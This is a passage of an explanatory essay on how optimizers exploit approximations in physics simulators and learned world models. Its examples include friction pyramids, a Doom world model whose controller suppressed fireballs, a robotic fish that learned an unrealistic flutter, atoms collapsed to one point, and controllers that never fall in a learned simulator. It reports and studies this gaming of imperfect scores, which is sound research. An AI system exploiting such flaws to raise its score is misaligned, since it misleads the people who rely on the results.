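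Finally, the proof checker could have a bug. Proof assistants limit this risk by leaving the final check to a small program called the kernel. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several kernels that different people wrote independently, in C++, Rust and Lean. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. Simulators can be checked the same way, by running a second one written from the same equations, but the method works better for kernels because the rules of logic allow no legitimate differences.

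### How AI changes the cost

The proof for the string took several person-months in 2012, and AI systems could now do much of that work. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean, then proved the translation correct for every possible input. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, had not expected this to be possible yet.

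AI wrote over 1,000 lines of code for the program that intersects solid shapes, and over 60,000 lines to prove it correct. That is about 60 lines of proof per line of code, compared with several hundred for the string program. The comparison is rough because Boldo and colleagues also had to formalize basic mathematics missing from Coq's library.

Ilin's plasma theorem gives a better idea of the human effort. Ilin wrote none of its 10,445 lines of Lean code. The project took ten days, about 50 hours of supervision and a $200 subscription. The same computing would have cost about $6,300 at pay-per-use prices. Aristotle, a specialized prover, proved 111 of the 220 statements that Ilin's system sent it and disproved 28, which exposed false assumptions early.

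Ilin also describes a larger project on the densest packing of spheres. Human experts wrote about 22,000 lines of definitions and statements, and an AI agent then filled in about 160,000 lines of missing proof in three weeks. People still need to check the definitions and statements, because a proof assistant can confirm that a proof matches its statement but not that the statement means what its author intended.

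Reading a specification can be much less work than checking the code. For the intersection program, a reviewer needs to read only 93 lines of specification. A physics engine would need a longer one, covering its friction laws, collision rules and simplified body shapes. A reviewer who read the friction law in Version B of the ramp could predict the creep without running the program. But somebody would still have to measure the friction between cardboard and wood to find out whether 0.5 is the right coefficient.

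## What optimizers exploit when the code has no known bug

Measuring the friction between cardboard and wood would settle the coefficient, but the friction law and the rest of the contact model would still be approximations. It is hard to show that an optimizer has exploited such an approximation, because researchers can rarely rule out a bug. Even PhysX, a widely used engine, had a threshold that threw cans out of baskets, so researchers can usually say only that the code has no known bug. The best evidence comes from cases where someone can name the approximation and explain how it raised the score.

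### How engines simplify contact

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe contact between rigid bodies with three laws. Bodies push each other but never pull, and the push ends when they separate. Friction can reach μ times the normal force N, whichever way it points. When a body slides, friction acts directly against the motion. Le Lidec and colleagues consider these laws open to debate but arguably better than the simplifications that replace them. Solving all three at once is hard, so most engines relax at least one:

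| Contact model | Used in | Bodies push only while touching | Same friction limit in every direction | Friction directly opposes sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Yes | No | No |
| Cone | MuJoCo, one of Drake's solvers | No | Yes | Yes |
| RaiSim | RaiSim | Yes | Yes | No |

The second law allows a sideways force of up to μN in every direction, so the permitted contact forces form a cone. The linear model replaces the cone with a pyramid, usually with four faces, which limits the two sideways components separately:

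|F₁| ≤ μN and |F₂| ≤ μN

A four-sided friction pyramid limits friction to μN along either axis but allows √2·μN along the diagonal, 41% more. With μ = 0.5, a box should slip once the slope of a ramp exceeds 0.5, or about 27 degrees. If the engine fixes the two axes in space and a designer turns the ramp to descend along the diagonal, the simulated box will hold until the slope reaches 0.71, or about 35 degrees. An optimizer rewarded for steep ramps that hold boxes could find this direction even if the code has no bugs. A pyramid with more faces reduces the error but takes more computation.

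The cone model applies a contact force to a sliding body across a small gap. The gap is h·μ·v, where h is the time step, μ is the friction coefficient and v is the sliding speed. At 1 m/s with μ = 0.5 and a 2 ms step, it is 1 mm. A shorter step shrinks the gap, so it would look like numerical error in a refinement check, even though it comes from the choice of contact model. Le Lidec and colleagues report that roboticists still disagree about whether the gap matters.

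MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, like a stiff spring. In reality the stiffness depends on the material, but MuJoCo derives part of the softness from the inertia of the moving bodies. This makes the equations easier to solve, but Le Lidec and colleagues see no physical justification for it.

They rewrote the solvers on a common code base to compare the contact models fairly. They concluded that some widely used approximations and algorithms can "severely widen the reality gap", the difference between simulated and real behaviour.

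### Simulated impacts and real ones

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses. In the Drake model they used, the normal force is

f = k(1 + b·δ′)·δ

where δ is the depth of overlap, δ′ is the rate at which it grows, k is the stiffness and b controls how much energy the impact loses. The best value of k was 10,800 newtons per metre, so the 3.6-newton cube would sink about a third of a millimetre if it rested on a single such contact.

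| Engine | Average position error, as a share of cube width | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction (measured value: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Steps shorter than 1/1480 of a second did not improve any engine's predictions, so most of the remaining error probably lies in the physical models. The averages also hide occasional abrupt failures, in which the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and the two landed on different faces.

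The friction values are more worrying for anyone who plans to optimize. Acosta and colleagues measured 0.18 by tilting the surface, but the engines reproduced the tosses best with values from 0.10 to 0.36, which presumably compensate for other errors in each model. An earlier paper, *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017), fitted six models to recorded impacts and similarly found the resulting parameters hard to interpret physically.

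A friction coefficient that suits tosses can be badly wrong for another task. If someone used Drake's 0.10 to design a ramp that moves this cube without a motor, the simulated cube would slide down a slope of 0.15 and earn the reward, but the real cube would not move. With Bullet's 0.36, the simulated cube would stay still on a slope of 0.3, where the real one would slide.

Acosta and colleagues also recorded 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and simulated the 50 milliseconds around each landing in Drake and MuJoCo. Both engines closely reproduced the robot's change in vertical speed across a wide range of contact settings. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, and the simulated body twisted more than the real one. Both engines applied the contact force at single points, which cannot resist twisting, whereas a real foot touches the ground over an area.

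Acosta and colleagues conclude that these engines can be suitable for designing and checking controllers that involve impacts. Their results support this for motions like the recorded tosses and jumps. But people chose those motions, and an optimizer could choose landings that the engine simulates inaccurately.

### Carbon atoms at a single point

William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cage of a buckyball. They used an evolutionary search that scored each arrangement with a well-vetted model of the energy between carbon atoms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search exploited a case the model didn't cover by putting all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's side asked why their model had left that case out.

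Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but a textbook one shows how a respectable model can have this flaw. The Buckingham potential combines a repulsion that grows exponentially as two atoms approach with an attraction proportional to 1/r⁶. If the distance r is 1 at the ideal spacing and the energy there is −1, one version is

V(r) = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶

| Distance r | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
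|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy V | −1 | 275 | 1,704 | −16,485 | −1,950,979 |

The formula behaves well near the ideal spacing. As the atoms get closer, the repulsion rises steeply but levels off at a finite value, while the attraction grows without limit. Two simulated atoms moving under these forces would almost never collapse together, because they would first have to cross a barrier about 1,700 times as high as the energy that binds them. Physicists could therefore use the formula for years without noticing the problem. In an evolutionary search, however, a single mutation can place two atoms on the far side of the barrier without moving them across it.

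The physicists changed their model to stop atoms from sharing a point. When the search ran again, it found more structures with very low energy, but these violated a different physical law, which Lehman and colleagues do not name. They class the case as a badly specified score, separate from their stories about bugs. This seems right, since the fix changed the physical model, but nobody has published enough detail to check that the code matched the model.

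Strange results from correct code are not always simulator exploits. In another of their stories, an evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best earlier designs and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The simulated optics may have been accurate, in which case the specification had left out a limit on thickness.

### The robotic fish

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, describe an approximation that they could write down in advance. They trained controllers for a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends its tail. To save computing time, their MuJoCo model works out the force of the water from the fish's speed at that instant and ignores the wake. If the tail beats with amplitude A and frequency f, then

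speed = 2πAf, and thrust is proportional to speed²

In the simulator, a 30-degree stroke once a second therefore produces as much thrust as a 3-degree flutter ten times a second. A real fish gets thrust from water that it sets swirling with large strokes.

When a controller could command the motor directly, it learned the flutter during training. Limiting the motor's speed did not prevent this, because the controller reached the same speed with smaller, faster beats. The researchers had fitted the water model to beats of 1 to 4 Hz. By a measure based on the square of the tail's speed, 92% of the motion in the fitting runs was below 4 Hz, compared with 44% under the unrestricted controller.

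The researchers then required the controller to set the size, frequency and shape of a rhythmic stroke, with a cap on the frequency. On the real fish, this version swam to targets in an outdoor pool. They never ran an unrestricted controller on the fish, so although they expected the flutter to fail there, they acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether it would. They also compared controllers in simulation, but they had trained those controllers with different versions of the water and motor models.

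A conclusive test would compare two controllers on the real machine, one whose high score in simulation depended on a single known approximation and one that could not exploit it, with everything else the same. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Researchers have little reason to risk a robot on a controller they already distrust, and a failure on hardware usually has several possible causes.

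### Learned simulators

Code and model are most separate in a learned simulator, a neural network that learns to predict the next state from recorded examples instead of using hand-written equations of motion. The code only carries out the network's arithmetic, so it can be free of bugs even when the predictions are wrong. The developers did not choose the network's approximations one by one, so no manual can list them.

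#### Fireballs that never form

Dharna and colleagues recount a well-known example from 2018, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained two networks to imitate the video game *Doom*. One compressed each picture into a short code, and the other predicted the next code. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, where it had to survive monsters that throw fireballs.

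In some runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Players of the real game cannot do this.

Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons for the exploitation. The controller could read the predicting network's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that disturbed the predictions. The controller also tended to reach situations unlike the recorded ones, where the network was often wrong. The real system was another computer program, which makes this a clear example of exploitation but weaker evidence about physical machines.

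#### A robot that does not fall in simulation

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies a network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh first rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, training losses and gradients were identical to those of the released code, but found two defects in the surrounding software. One did no measurable harm to training, and the other affected only the released evaluation.

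The developers had released 10,000 rows of recorded data, covering 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground without a fall. Singh trained new networks on this recording, then used three of them as simulators to train controllers. In these simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same controllers in physics, they fell in all 80 episodes.

"Physics" here means another simulator, Singh's hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. The audit involved no hardware, and the recording came from a third simulator, Isaac Lab.

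The training scores were also misleading. The three controllers that always fell had earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in their own simulators, while a controller trained in the developers' released network earned 2.07 there but fell in only 10% of its physics episodes.

The developers' own controller fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the same MuJoCo model, so walking is possible there and the learned simulators are the more likely cause of the falls. Differences between MuJoCo and Isaac Lab could still have caused some of them. When Singh replayed recorded commands in the MuJoCo model, the model predicted the motion well for about half a second. After two seconds its error was 1.04, compared with 0.69 for a forecast that the robot would not move.

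Singh's diagnosis supports this. The part of the network that predicts falls had been trained without any examples of them. Even when Singh gave the networks the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failed controllers' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' controller.

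#### Accuracy and exploitation

The audit shows that one-step error, the usual measure of accuracy, can mislead efforts to fix the problem with a more accurate network. A learned simulator receives its own predictions as input, so its errors can build up. Networks trained to predict one step at a time had about 14% less error after one step than networks trained on eight of their own steps, but 2.6 times as much after two seconds. Over two seconds, a small error more than tripled in the one-step networks and shrank by more than half in the eight-step networks.

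Better predictions did not reliably produce better controllers either. Singh further trained the released network, which could produce walking controllers, on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 resulting copies predicted that model's motion more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. In 13 of them, most of the controllers Singh then trained failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates to the network were enough to cause this.

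Singh also trained a network from scratch on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the network's predictions were uncertain, to keep the controller in states similar to the training data. The controller learned to end each simulated episode after one step, because the penalty for continuing outweighed the reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in the training design, so the result is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties in general.

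Singh also ran the developers' controller inside each simulator and measured how well it walked. This measure was much better than prediction error eight steps ahead at ranking the simulators by the quality of the controllers they produced. The test was secondary and covered 19 versions of one network, so the result needs repeating on other robots.

### Crude simulators that worked

Many controllers trained in simplified physics work on real robots. RaiSim breaks the third law of contact, but Le Lidec and colleagues list it among the first simulators used to train controllers that worked on real four-legged robots.

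Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *The Open Ant*. They built a small physical version of the four-legged Ant robot from Gymnasium and modelled it in MuJoCo. They trained 2,304 controllers in simulation, chose ten that covered a wide range of simulated speeds, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten made it walk in the right direction.

The ranking transferred less well to the robot. The fastest controller in simulation came sixth on the robot, about what would be expected of one picked at random. Selection tends to favour designs whose performance the simulator overestimates, which may explain the drop, but Lupu and colleagues did not trace the cause. Any of the ten controllers would have been good enough for an engineer who only needed the robot to walk, but the simulator was not a reliable way to find the fastest.

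The robot's design limited what the search could exploit. The controllers commanded joint positions, and the simulated motors had the same force limits as the real ones, so a controller could not gain speed from unrealistically strong legs. The joint limits prevent the robot from hitting itself, which rules out collisions like the ones that threw Sims's creatures into the air. The ten controllers were also a sample from across the range of speeds, whereas an optimizer would have kept only the fastest.

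The fish worked despite much larger errors. Its simulator had no wake, and the simulated motor was far stiffer and quicker than the real one. The researchers also mistakenly set the frequency cap on the real fish to 6 Hz instead of the 4 Hz used in training. The fish still came within 20 cm of 13 of 22 fixed targets, and of 7 of 8 when the researchers disturbed it. Maloney and colleagues credit the restriction on the stroke, since a simulator only has to be accurate for the motions its controller can produce. Feedback also helped, because the fish kept correcting its course using the target's position from the camera.

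Researchers often train controllers with domain randomization, changing the simulator's parameters at random between episodes so that a controller cannot depend on one exact value of friction or mass. This helps when parameter values are uncertain, but not when every version of the simulator shares the same error. For example, Maloney and colleagues varied the coefficients of their water model by up to 20%, but under their thrust formula such a change affects a slow stroke and a fast flutter equally. Acosta and colleagues write that the method works best when the ranges are small and the rest of the physics is accurate, and that researchers rarely vary any contact parameter except friction.

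The size of the search matters too. Training a controller can take billions of simulator calls, according to Le Lidec and colleagues, while AI systems that design hardware currently make far fewer official tests. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 design tasks, mostly optical devices and circuits, and scored the results in simulators. The agent with the highest average score, GPT-6 Astra, used about 25 trial evaluations per task and met the engineering targets on five of the 26. Some tasks also applied about 50 checks, such as geometry, temperature and whether the simulation had converged.

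Momeni and colleagues do not report that any agent exploited the physics, but they warn that a passing design may behave differently in a physical experiment. They scored designs only in simulation, so a design that exploited an approximation and passed every check would have counted as a success.
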